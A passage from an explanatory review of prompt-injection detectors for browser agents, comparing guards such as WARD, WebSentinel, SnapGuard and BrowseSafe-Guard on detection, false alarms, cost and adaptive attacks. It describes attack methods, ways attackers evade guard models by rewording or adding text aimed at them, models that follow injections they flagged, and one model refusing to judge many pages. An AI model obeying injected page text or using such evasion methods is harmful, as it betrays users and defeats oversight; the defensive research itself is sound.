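Training made both guards catch far more attacks, but WebAgentGuard also raised more false alarms after training, while WARD raised fewer. A likely reason is that their harmless training examples differed. WebAgentGuard's clean pages contained no inserted requests, so it could learn that any inserted request means an attack. WARD's training data included thousands of harmless pop-ups and messages in the same places as the malicious ones.

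On Chen and colleagues' own synthetic pages, WebAgentGuard caught 98% of the attacks and GPT-4.1 caught 50%. This gap probably comes more from different definitions of an attack than from different ability. The inserted requests were ordinary and mostly harmless, so GPT-4.1 may not have classified them as attacks. On EIA, where the attacker wants the user's personal data, GPT-4.1 caught 97% and did slightly better than WebAgentGuard.

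WARD's results also depended on which kinds of page were in its training data. A version trained only on the imitation platforms caught 99% of the VPI-Bench attacks but only 81% of the pop-ups. Another version, trained only on real websites with added pop-ups and banners, caught every pop-up but only 76% of the VPI-Bench attacks, many of which are emails or messages. When trained on both kinds of data, WARD caught at least 98% of the attacks in each test. This fits Liu's finding that, on tool outputs, detectors did best when the inputs resembled their training data.

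### Checking each part against the rest of the page

Wang and colleagues trained no model for WebSentinel. The detector first extracts eight kinds of "segments of interest" from a page's HTML: forms, duplicated elements, pop-ups, comments, GitLab issues, emails, messages and scripts that change pixels. Simple code patterns find all of them except pop-ups, whose code varies too much. GPT-4o finds those, using a long prompt that explains what does and doesn't count as a pop-up. On a set of clean pages, the code patterns alone found 1% of the pop-ups, GPT-4o with a short prompt found 65%, and GPT-4o with the long prompt found all of them.

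GPT-4o then examines each segment alongside a shortened version of the page. It checks whether the segment repeats an existing element, duplicates the purpose of another part of the page, pressures or misleads the reader, or requests sensitive data without good reason. Each kind of segment also has its own checks. WebSentinel flags the page if any segment fails.

This design can catch the misleading address field on the kettle shop's page because the page already has an address field. WebSentinel missed only 1.2% of the 2,542 EIA pages, which contain similar misleading fields.

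Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The false alarms in this table come from only 76 clean Mind2Web pages.

| Version | EIA pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full WebSentinel | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Whole page at once, no extraction | 62% | 40% |
| Segments alone, without the page | 50% | 55% |
| A yes-or-no question in place of the checks | 30% | 20% |

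In the ablation, WebSentinel did no better than guessing without extraction or without the rest of the page. PromptArmor did about as well as the full WebSentinel on these pages by giving GPT-4o the whole page with a different prompt, so the ablation doesn't prove that detectors in general need either one. It shows that WebSentinel's long list of checks works only when GPT-4o has one segment to check and a page to compare it with.

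WebSentinel's advantage is much larger on other attacks. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.991 for WebSentinel and 0.871 for PromptArmor, the best baseline. It describes these as accuracies over all pages, but the numbers match an average over ten groups of pages, in which 70 clean pages with pop-ups count as much as 2,542 EIA pages. With every page weighted equally, WebSentinel would score about 0.990 and PromptArmor about 0.93. Neither average is wrong, but weighting pages equally halves the gap, from 12 percentage points to 6. More than half of the 12 points come from the Pop-up attack, where PromptArmor missed 65% of the pages and WebSentinel missed 1%.

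WebSentinel can also locate the malicious part of a page, so a developer could remove only that part. The average overlap between the segments it flagged and the injected ones was 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match.

The main weakness is the list of segments. Wang and colleagues' paper matches each kind of segment to an attack that uses it, and the test uses those same attacks. The pattern for pixel changes looks for the command that WebInject uses, and Wang is also the first author of *WebInject*. The patterns for emails and messages look for particular names in the code that a real email service is unlikely to use. The paper's comment patterns are for Reddit and GitLab, so a developer would have to add one for the kettle shop's reviews. The 0.991 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can judge a segment once it has the right one, but weak evidence that WebSentinel would find the right segment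 on an unfamiliar site.

### Detecting attacks in a screenshot without a large model

*SnapGuard* takes a much cheaper approach, for agents that see only screenshots. It combines a visual test with a search for suspicious words.

The visual test measures how much the image varies from place to place. At each pixel, software calculates g, the size of the change in brightness between that pixel and its neighbours. The score is the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

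φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

SnapGuard gives each screenshot a score and flags those below 4,450, on the theory that malicious content makes an image unusually smooth. Pages with photographs, small text and many buttons score higher than plain ones.

For its word search, SnapGuard runs text recognition on the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the nearly white areas inverted, which can reveal faint text. It then looks for four kinds of phrases: prompts to click or type, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions.

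SnapGuard's developers tested it on a slightly enlarged version of the images in *WAInjectBench*. Its F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a prompt, but the two had very different detection rates.

| Images | SnapGuard flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-up | 70% | 84% |
| WASP | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench | 81–82% | 89–93% |
| WebInject | 53% | 0% |
| VWA-Adv product images | 75% | 4% |
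| VWA-Adv screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless product images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o did at least as well as SnapGuard on every attack that a person could see. SnapGuard's F1 is higher because it did better on WebInject and the altered product images, but it also raised many more false alarms. If one page in a hundred contained an attack, and SnapGuard flagged attacks and harmless images at its average rates of 66% and 9%, about 93% of its flags would be false alarms. F1 doesn't reflect this because it was calculated as if half of all images contained attacks.

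Even the results for WebInject may be misleading. The paper's examples of malicious images score 457 and 2,672, far below the roughly 17,000 of its harmless examples, even though the attack's small pixel changes should make an image slightly rougher. The difference is probably so large because some of the attacked images show plainer pages. Running SnapGuard on the same pages before the attack, as Wang and colleagues did for WebSentinel, would test this. Until then, the 53% could partly measure how plain the WebInject pages are.

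### False alarms during whole tasks

To measure how false alarms affect whole tasks, Cao and colleagues ran WARD and WebAgentGuard alongside three agents on 802 harmless WebArena tasks. Each agent took about 7,300 to 7,600 steps in total.

| Guard | Steps flagged | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 5–7% | 6–9 points |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | 12–14% | 8–11 points |
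| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.2–0.35% | 0.3–0.4 points |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0.2–0.25% | 0.3–0.4 points |

These are excellent results for WARD. With the GPT-4o agent, it raised false alarms on about 0.25% of steps, or about 19 of 7,605, and the agent completed only two or three fewer tasks. Tasks took nine or ten steps on average, so if false alarms were independent across steps, WARD would interrupt about 2% of harmless tasks. A guard with WebAgentGuard's 13% false alarm rate would interrupt about three quarters of them. The drop in completed tasks is smaller than that, probably because false alarms cluster and because the agents would have failed some of the interrupted tasks anyway.

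Chen and colleagues reported only a slight drop for WebAgentGuard, but they tested it on WebArena's shopping and map sites. In the later test, the larger guard flagged 6% to 11% of the steps on those two sites and 14% to 28% on the imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. The rates may be higher on GitLab and Reddit because posts and issue reports often contain requests to other people.

WebAgentGuard's false-positive rate also varied widely between sets of harmless pages. The larger version flagged none of the 500 clean pages in Chen and colleagues' synthetic test and 1.3% of those in WARD's own test set, but 12% to 14% of the WebArena steps. A low rate on separate pages is therefore not enough to show that a guard is usable. WARD has passed the harder WebArena test, but WebArena has only a handful of sites, and a user's agent might visit hundreds.

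### Speed and cost

The reported times come from different computers and inputs, so they give only a rough idea of which guards could run fast enough for an agent.

| Detector | Time per check | Hardware or model |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | Under 1 second | Not given |
| WebSentinel | Not given in seconds | GPT-4o, several calls per page |
| WebAgentGuard | 2.2 or 3.2 seconds in its own paper, 8.8–10.0 in *WARD* | One H200, a data-centre graphics processor |
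| SnapGuard | 1.8 seconds | No graphics processor |
| WARD | 2.2–2.5 seconds | One H200 |

The difference for WebAgentGuard matters because a guard that runs in parallel with the agent delays the user unless it finishes first. Cao and colleagues measured the GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash agents at 4.8 and 3.6 seconds per step on WebArena, so WebAgentGuard would have delayed each step by about four to six seconds. The two papers used the same kind of processor but may have run the model with different software. WARD is faster mainly because it is smaller and generates about a third as much text before its verdict.

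Some general models are also too slow for this job. In the BrowseSafe tests, the versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while GPT-5 took about 2. GPT-5 did about as well with a low reasoning setting as with a high one.

SnapGuard spends nearly all of its 1.8 seconds reading the text in the screenshot. How long this step takes depends heavily on the software. DeepSeek-OCR, which the developers used to prepare input for the text detectors in their comparison, needed 79 seconds per screenshot.

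WebSentinel is probably the most expensive of the five per page, because GPT-4o has to judge every segment. The clean forum and GitLab pages in its test had about 30 segments each, so one page could require about 30 calls, though these could run in parallel. Without the step that removes irrelevant parts of the page before each call, checking the EIA pages took 11 times as many tokens and six times as long, with almost the same accuracy.

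None of the five papers gives a price per page or per task. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement in which a small detector decides the clear cases and only the uncertain ones go to a slower reasoning model. They didn't measure how well this works or how many pages would need the second check.

### Tests by the developers themselves

All the results so far come from developers testing their own detector, or using someone else's as a baseline for it. They know their own system best and have little reason to tune a competitor's. BrowseSafe often did much worse when other researchers ran it, as the previous section described. It caught 19% of the attacks in WARD's test set, compared with 84% in its own paper.

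The 84% could still be correct. Some of the attacks in WARD's test set appear only in the screenshot, which BrowseSafe can't read. The test also gave BrowseSafe page text with most of the HTML removed, although the model was trained on full HTML. But a developer who gives BrowseSafe something other than full HTML should expect a result closer to the second figure.

WebAgentGuard offers a fairer comparison because Cao and Chen, who contributed equally to *WebAgentGuard*, are also *WARD*'s first two authors.

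| Attacks caught | Smaller guard, own paper | In *WARD* | Larger guard, own paper | In *WARD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 71% | 38% | 90% | 76% |
| EIA | 96% | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| VPI-Bench | 86% | 90% | 88% | 78% |

The larger guard did worse on all three attacks, but the smaller one did about as well as before on EIA and slightly better on VPI-Bench. The biggest drops were on Pop-up, which the group had rebuilt so that the attack appeared only in the screenshot. So even people who know a guard well can get quite different results for it when they change the test pages.

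The *WARD* paper compares its guard with 25 others. WebSentinel isn't among them, and Cao and colleagues left out SnapGuard because they couldn't obtain its code. None of the five papers reports an independent test of WebSentinel, SnapGuard or WARD, so it is unclear whether their scores would fall in the same way.

WARD had near-perfect recall on four attack sets from outside its training data, but this test was also not fully independent. Cao was the first author of *VPI-Bench*, and the group built its own version of the Pop-up attack. WARD's training data contains pop-ups, emails, messages and posts, where most of the attacks in Pop-up, VPI-Bench and WASP also appear. Cao and colleagues argue that the designs and wording differ a great deal between the training and test pages. Their example of two pop-ups supports this, but training still showed the guard where attacks were likely to be.

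EIA is the best test of whether WARD can detect a new kind of attack, because WARD's training data has no category for malicious forms. WARD caught all 1,414 of EIA's attacks, but Gemma 3, a small open model with no special training, caught 97% of them, so these pages may be too easy to distinguish a very good guard from a fairly good one. WASP is too small, because a guard that catches all 21 of its attacker goals could still miss more than one in ten similar goals.

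The EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP tests also had no harmless pages. WARD raised few false alarms on WebArena, so it doesn't flag every post or issue report, but there is less evidence about how it handles ordinary forms that ask for personal data. Before using WARD on real shopping sites, a developer should test it on genuine checkout pages, where forms legitimately ask for an address and a card number.

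## What do injections from real websites show?

The strongest general-purpose models of 2026 detect nearly all the injections that Perplexity has collected from real websites, but most also flag about 14% to 28% of the clean pages in the same test. The detection rates are high partly because the researchers used similar models to select the injections for the collection.

BrowseSafe++, by Chen and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, is a collection of 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair has an attacked page and a matched control. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 reuse attacks from BrowseSafe, Perplexity's 2025 benchmark. Every pair includes a user task, the outcome the agent should reach and the change the attacker wants. Each page is available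 as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

### How a million pages became 32,187 pairs

The table shows how many pages or pairs were left after each stage.

| Stage | From live websites | From BrowseSafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect candidate pages | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| 2. Remove duplicates and mask personal data | 1,092,957 | – |
| 3. Vote on whether the page contains an injection | 58,036 | 7,297 |
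| 4. Rewrite the page around the injection | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| 5. Build the attacked page and its control | – | – |
| 6. Produce the four views and check them | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| 7. Final review | 32,187 | 6,488 |

A live page could enter the collection if Perplexity's own injection classifier flagged it or if it matched one of 25 text patterns. The classifier flagged about 603,000 of the candidates, and the researchers took up to 3,000 of the others per day.

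The vote removed far more pages than any other stage. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice, and a page needed at least four of the six votes to stay. Only 5.3% of the live pages received four or more.

To protect privacy, Claude Haiku 4.5 then replaced the names, brands and contact details on each page and rewrote the longer passages, but left the injection unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 checked that no real content remained, that the page looked realistic and that the injection made sense there. People checked about a tenth of the pages. Chen and colleagues put the injection into the rewritten page to make the attacked version, and used the same page without the injection as the control.

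In the sixth stage, Sonnet 5 checked that the injection appeared in all four views and that the control looked harmless in all four. This stage removed 30% of the pairs from live sites but only 5% of those from BrowseSafe. Real injections may depend more on one view, or the pages around them may contain more text that Sonnet 5 took for an attack. The published counts don't separate these causes.

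Chen and colleagues moved injections that didn't appear in every view, so some that attackers had hidden may now be in visible text. BrowseSafe++ can therefore measure how well a detector recognises the same words in different views, but not how often a real injection would be missing from the view the detector reads.

The final review removed pages with too little text or broken HTML, and pairs that still contained real prose, real web addresses or private information.

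### What the injections look like

About 86% of the injections are in ordinary text, such as paragraphs, forum posts, shared documents and emails. The most common technique, used in a quarter of the pairs, is to give the agent a new role. In 43% of the pairs the aim is an action the user didn't ask for, in 34% it is to disrupt the task, and in 18% it is to extract data.

Blogs and news sites make up 36% of the pairs from live websites. Marketplaces and checkout pages together make up under 4%, with only 69 pairs from checkout pages. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the kettle shop's order form.

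In 24% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language. This is realistic, but it may make those injections easier to spot.

We can't tell why somebody put an injection on a live website just by finding it there. A blog post or shared document may contain a prompt that its writer meant for a different chatbot. The prompt could still redirect a browser agent, so a detector may be right to flag it, but the 32,187 pairs are not a count of deliberate attacks on browser agents.

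### Which injections are probably missing

The selection favours injections that are easy to recognise. Of the selected injections, 96% are labelled explicit in style, while only 61% of the attacked text segments in *WAInjectBench* contain an explicit instruction. Real attackers may prefer explicit commands, or the selection may have left out less obvious attacks.

Every stage could miss a misleading form label like the one on the kettle shop's page. The label contains no command for a classifier to flag, and it probably matches none of the 25 patterns. Even if it became a candidate, the voting models would check for an instruction that tries to redirect the agent, and the label has none.

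This makes the detection rates somewhat circular. At least two of the three voting models had already recognised each injection from a live site, since no model had more than two votes. GPT-5.5 was one of the voters and later took the detection test, so its high score there provides little evidence about injections that models of its kind don't recognise.

Researchers could look for missed attacks by labelling a random sample of the pages that neither the classifier nor the patterns picked out, but the sample would have to be very large if injections are rare. The 5.3% of candidates that passed the vote isn't an estimate of how common injections are on the web, because a classifier or a pattern had already picked out every candidate.

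### Detection by 2026 models

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 9,175 pairs. Each model received the detection prompt from BrowseSafe and one view of a page at a time, but not the user's task. The table gives ranges across the three text views. The shares of attacked pages follow from the published F1, accuracy and false-positive rates. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that the same researchers trained on the benchmark's other pairs.

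| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92–98% | 1–7% | 93–98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% | 14–15% | 91–92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 19–21% | 89–90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 18–23% | 89–91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98–99% | 21–28% | 87–90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 93–94% | 20–24% | 86–87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–80% | 4–5% | 84–87 |
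| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94–98% | 67–71% | 72–74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11–16% | 1–6% | 20–26 |

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 HTML pages, ten of which contain an injection. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would catch nine or ten of the injections and raise about 142 false alarms, while Opus 5.5 would catch eight and raise about 40. An agent that stops at every flag would need a more accurate detector than either.

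Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages. It flagged only 7% to 9% of the clean pages it did judge. But it refused 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so a developer has to decide what the agent should do after a refusal. Treating each refusal as a flag more than doubles the false alarms.

The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary browsing, because the controls are versions of pages that a classifier had already flagged as suspicious or that had matched a pattern. The prompt may also affect the rates. Sonnet 5 had judged every control harmless while Chen and colleagues were building the benchmark, but it flagged 21% to 28% of the test controls when given the detection prompt.

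One possible cause is that the detection prompt lists unfamiliar or imitation web domains among the signs of an attack, and the rewriting gave every company and web address on the page an invented name. A clean page could therefore look like a fake one. The prompt also told the models to prefer the "safe" label unless malicious intent was clear, which should have limited this effect. Nobody has tested the same models with a different prompt on these pages.

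### BrowseSafe-Guard and the pairwise loss

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Both start from an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. For each pair, training minimises

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its control, and f is the detector's score, which is higher when an attack seems more likely. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the score fits the correct label (1 for attacked, 0 for clean). These two terms train the detector to judge each page separately, as it must in use.

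The last term compares the two pages and is small only when the attacked page scores well above its control. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows as z rises. The margin m is 0.5, and the weight λ is 0.75 for text and 0.5 for screenshots.

Suppose the attacked page scores 2.0 and its control scores 1.8. The penalty is softplus(0.5 − 2.0 + 1.8), or 0.85. If the control's score falls to −2.0, the penalty falls to 0.03. A detector that had only learned to give higher scores to pages about passwords would raise both scores by the same amount, which wouldn't reduce the penalty.

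This is a sensible way to use matched controls, but Chen and colleagues don't report results for the same detector without the last term. The good scores could come mainly from training on about 29,500 pairs that resemble the test pairs.

In use, the text detector splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest window score as the page's score. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds on pairs from the training set. With a stricter threshold, the detector has a false-positive rate between 0.8% and 1.2% and catches about 97% of the attacked HTML pages and about 83% of those in the other two views. It raises fewer false alarms than Opus 5.5 and misses fewer attacks.

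Checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18 on a rented graphics processor, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Each page takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds.

### Could BrowseSafe-Guard have learned a shortcut?

The same injection can appear on several websites, so a random split could put copies in both the training and test sets. Chen and colleagues give the sizes of the two sets and say that both pages of a pair are always in the same set, but they mention no rule for keeping copies of an injection together.

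But exact copies can't explain much of the score. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues count 30,552 distinct texts among the 32,187 injections from live sites. Their count leaves out some texts with inconsistent labels, so at most 1,635 of the injections are repeats. With a random split, at most about 600 of the 9,175 test pairs would be expected to contain a live-site injection that also appears word for word in the training set.

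Near copies could matter more. If someone posts the same text on a hundred forums with a different link each time, the posts count as a hundred distinct injections. Splitting the data by attacker or website would make the test harder, as would splitting it by date. The benchmark allows a split by date because every live-site injection is dated, but the paper reports no results for one.

Attacks seem to change over time. The share of live-site injections that give the agent a new role rose from 21% in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues also cite new combinations of technique, position and goal in every quarter of 2026, but this is weaker evidence, because a growing sample would keep turning up rare combinations even if attacks stayed the same. The rate of new combinations fell from about ten per 1,000 distinct injections in the first half of 2026 to five per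 1,000 in the third quarter.

The rewriting may have created another shortcut. On an attacked page, the injection is the only long passage that Haiku 4.5 didn't write, and the control has no such passage. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to flag text whose style differs from the rest of the page. It would score well on the test pairs but fail on real pages, which mix many people's writing.

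BrowseSafe-Guard's results are compatible with a shortcut of this kind. Its F1 is about five points higher on HTML than on the other text views, while GPT-6 Astra's is almost the same on all three. Inserting the injection may have left traces in the page's code that only a trained detector learned to use. But HTML also contains real clues that the other views leave out, and these could explain the gap instead. Adding a harmless passage to each control, also in its original wording, would help distinguish the two explanations.

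### How much the page view matters

Changing the view affects weaker models much more than stronger ones. GPT-6 Astra caught 96% to 97% of the attacks in every text view. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 74% in HTML but 62% in Markdown. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 46% of the clean pages in HTML and 26% in the accessibility tree.

The detectors' rankings change a little between views. GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and a lower one on the other two views, but the gap is never much more than a point. Over 17 detectors, Kendall's rank correlation between HTML and Markdown is 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of detectors keep the same order. Rankings were far less stable in Liu's comparison of BIPIA and AgentDojo, where the correlation was 0.01. For a developer choosing a detector, the source of the test data probably matters more than the view.

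The view also changes which attacks a model catches. In Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that change the agent's role or preferences or offer it tools, but by only 4 points for those that openly tell it to ignore earlier instructions. Chen and colleagues cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters, which may explain some of the loss.

Checking all three text views and counting a flag in any of them raised GPT-OSS's recall from 74% to 88%. The paper doesn't give the false-positive rate for this combination, but it must be at least 35%, the model's rate on the accessibility tree alone.

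For screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard takes as input a small image of the whole page and overlapping full-width strips at a larger size. Chen and colleagues compared it with four prompted models.

| Detector | Attacked screenshots flagged | Clean screenshots flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6% | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% | 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% | 65 |
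| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% | 34 |

The four prompted models are all small or cheap, so these results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would do. The benchmark also contains only injections in readable text, so it provides no evidence about attacks like WebInject that change a page's pixels.

### Models that flag an injection and follow it

A model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one and still obey it while doing another task. Chen and colleagues had 15 of the models carry out the user's task on each attacked page, with simulated tools for opening links, sending emails, submitting forms and saving notes. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model had followed the injection. The models followed it in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the Markdown version of the page in the separate detection test.

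GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5, 2.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.8% for Opus 5.5 and 19.7% for Sonnet 5. Llama 3.1 8B failed differently, missing the injection and then following it on 19% of pages.

For comparison with the 74%, the 15 models flagged an average of about 78% of all the attacked Markdown pages, judging by their published scores. A model was therefore almost as likely to flag an injection it followed as any other injection. Across the group, being able to recognise an injection seems to have given the models little protection against following it. This average combines very different models, though, and the relationship within a single model could be stronger.

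These figures also don't measure how often attacks succeed. The model had instructions to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, whereas many real agents would pause before a risky action. The judge also counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a tone or format requested only in the injection. In another experiment, which counted only attacks that achieved their whole goal, unrevised injections from the benchmark succeeded against Sonnet 5 in about 2% of tasks.

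The result supports running a detector separately from the agent, because the agent in this test never saw its own verdict. Blocking the pages each model flagged would have prevented most of the 8,182 cases. For some models, it would also have blocked many clean pages. Sonnet 5, for example, flagged 21% of the clean Markdown pages. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-4.1's judgments and its actions, using tool outputs instead of web pages.

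### What browser makers publish

Companies that sell browser agents publish much less about their own detectors. Anthropic has released attack success rates but not the detection and false-positive rates of its classifiers. These missing rates matter because safeguards can differ greatly in effect. In Anthropic's November 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, the newer safeguards cut the automated attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, while the original ones cut it only to 7.6%.

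In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026), stronger attacks by professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against the same model without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards removed about a twentieth of the successful attacks, compared with more than four fifths in the other test.

The classifiers may have missed the new attacks, or they may have caught them and the model may have gone ahead anyway. The second is possible because a flag only warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A published detection rate would distinguish these two failures, which need different fixes.

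The newer system adds a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 alone and never with both kinds of classifier. Anthropic doesn't report how much each classifier contributed, or how often they interfere with harmless tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that result is still compatible with attacks working in up to about 2% of similar ones.

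OpenAI's information is harder to piece together. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that the company launched its Atlas browser with few details about the browser's defences against injections. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated attacks and further training of the agent's model. It also mentions monitoring as a defence, but gives no detection, false-positive or attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for indirect injections against three GPT-5.6 models. Those figures cover emails, files and tools as well as web pages, and don't measure a detector.

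Google's post about Chrome gives no rates for the classifier that checks each page. Parker writes that engineers use attack success rates from Google's automated tests to judge each change to the system, but the post doesn't include those rates either.

In a post updated in May 2026, the browser maker Brave describes a second model that compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's request and doesn't directly receive the page's content. If the actions don't match the request, the browser warns the user and asks for permission. Brave acknowledges that a page could still influence this checker through what the agent writes, and doesn't say how often the checker misses an attack or warns needlessly.

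Perplexity has published the most detailed results, but they are for BrowseSafe-Guard, not for the classifier that flagged the 603,000 candidate pages. The construction figures allow a rough estimate for that classifier. Even if all 58,036 pages that survived the vote had come from its flags, about nine in ten of the flagged pages would have failed the vote. Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag generously, and the voting models may have rejected some real attacks. But one would expect a large majority of a detector's flags to go unconfirmed in everyday use, where clean pages far outnumber attacked ones.

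## What happens when attackers adapt?

A detector that catches nearly every attack in a fixed test set can still fail against an attacker who revises the attack and tries again. In a test by Chen and colleagues, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 95% of the original injections, but an automated attacker with up to 64 tries per task succeeded in 84% of the tasks.

The detection rate on fixed attacks is an upper bound on protection, because an attacker can always try the fixed attack first and revise it only if it fails. If x₀ is the fixed attack and A is the set of all attacks available to the attacker, including x₀, then

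min over x in A of TPR(x) ≤ TPR(x₀)

An adaptive test lowers this bound but doesn't establish the true value, because a more skilled attacker may find an attack that the test missed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting their attacks to each one.

Most adaptive tests of detectors for web agents come from the detectors' own developers. The main exception is *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested other researchers' detectors.

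| Detector tested | Attacker | Feedback to the attacker | Tries | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, on WASP | People rewording by hand | None described | One rewording described | The authors of *WAInjectBench*, one of whom also worked on PromptArmor |
| WebSentinel, on VPI-Bench | AgentVigil, an automated attack program | Results of queries, no access to model internals | Up to 20 steps | WebSentinel's developers |
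| WARD, text aimed at the guard | Fixed text | None | 1 | WARD's developers |
| WARD, repeated attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | The guard's verdicts and reasoning, and a validator's comments | Up to 10 | WARD's developers |
| WARD, SnapGuard and others | Qwen3-VL-8B | The defence's output and what the agent did | Up to 10 | Outside researchers |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Three language models | What the agent did and which parts of the goal it missed | Up to 64 | BrowseSafe-Guard's developers |

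### Evading the detector and harming the user

Most attacks harm the user only if they get past the detector and the agent then obeys them. Suppose an attacker rewrites the kettle review until a detector no longer flags it. The new wording may be so mild that the agent ignores it and buys the cheapest kettle anyway.

Suppose that 30 of 100 rewritten reviews pass the detector, and that 30 of the 100 would make an unprotected agent buy the wrong kettle. The attacker succeeds 30 times if these are the same 30 reviews, and never if the two sets don't overlap. Both rates are 30% in either case, so testers have to record both outcomes for each attempt. They also have to record whether the alarm came before the agent paid, because a later alarm can't prevent the purchase.

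The two rates diverged widely in Wang and colleagues' test of WebSentinel. AgentVigil's attacks turned the agent's next action towards the attacker's goal 64% of the time without WebSentinel and 6% with it, although the share of attacks that WebSentinel missed rose from 0.7% to 2%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that text has to become less harmful to pass WebSentinel's checks.

At most 2% of the attacks both evaded WebSentinel and redirected the agent, because WebSentinel missed only 2%. The 6% therefore probably includes attacks that it flagged. The sample may have been small, though. The three rates measured with AgentVigil (64%, 6% and 2%) are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 attacks with a single miss. One miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

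When Liu and colleagues reworded the WASP attacks, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%, or from 59 to 30 of the 84 segments. The paper's main results give 61% for the original attacks, so the relative drop may be closer to two fifths than to half. The researchers didn't test the new versions on an agent, so some of those that PromptArmor missed may no longer work. But they also didn't optimise the wording against the detector, so a determined attacker could probably lower the detection rate further.

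A detector can also prevent less harm than its high detection rate suggests. Before any revision, the injections in Chen and colleagues' test succeeded in 41 of 1,024 tasks without BrowseSafe-Guard and in 14 with it. The detector blocked 95% of the pages but prevented only two thirds of the successful injections. The injections that still worked may have been harder to detect, or some may have succeeded because the page was blocked, for instance if the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

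### Text aimed at the guard

A guard model reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can also add text meant to influence the guard's verdict. Cao and colleagues added such text to the attacked examples in five test sets, using different text for WARD and WebAgentGuard. The table gives the share of attacks that the larger version of each guard caught when the text was in both the HTML and the screenshot.

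| Attack | WebAgentGuard, ordinary attacks | WebAgentGuard, with text aimed at it | WARD with such text, before training on it | WARD with such text, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 76% | 36% | 28% | 100% |
| EIA | 85% | 50% | 26% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench | 78% | 51% | 17% | 100% |
| WASP | 58% | 56% | 46% | 100% |

WARD was at least as vulnerable as WebAgentGuard before its developers trained it on 10,500 attacks of this kind. Afterwards, both sizes of WARD caught every attack in all five test sets, wherever the text appeared. The test text wasn't in the training data, but it had the same purpose as the training attacks, and nobody revised it after it failed. The result is therefore good evidence that training can fix a known weakness, but little evidence of how WARD would perform against an attacker who looks for a new one.

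### Repeated attempts against WARD

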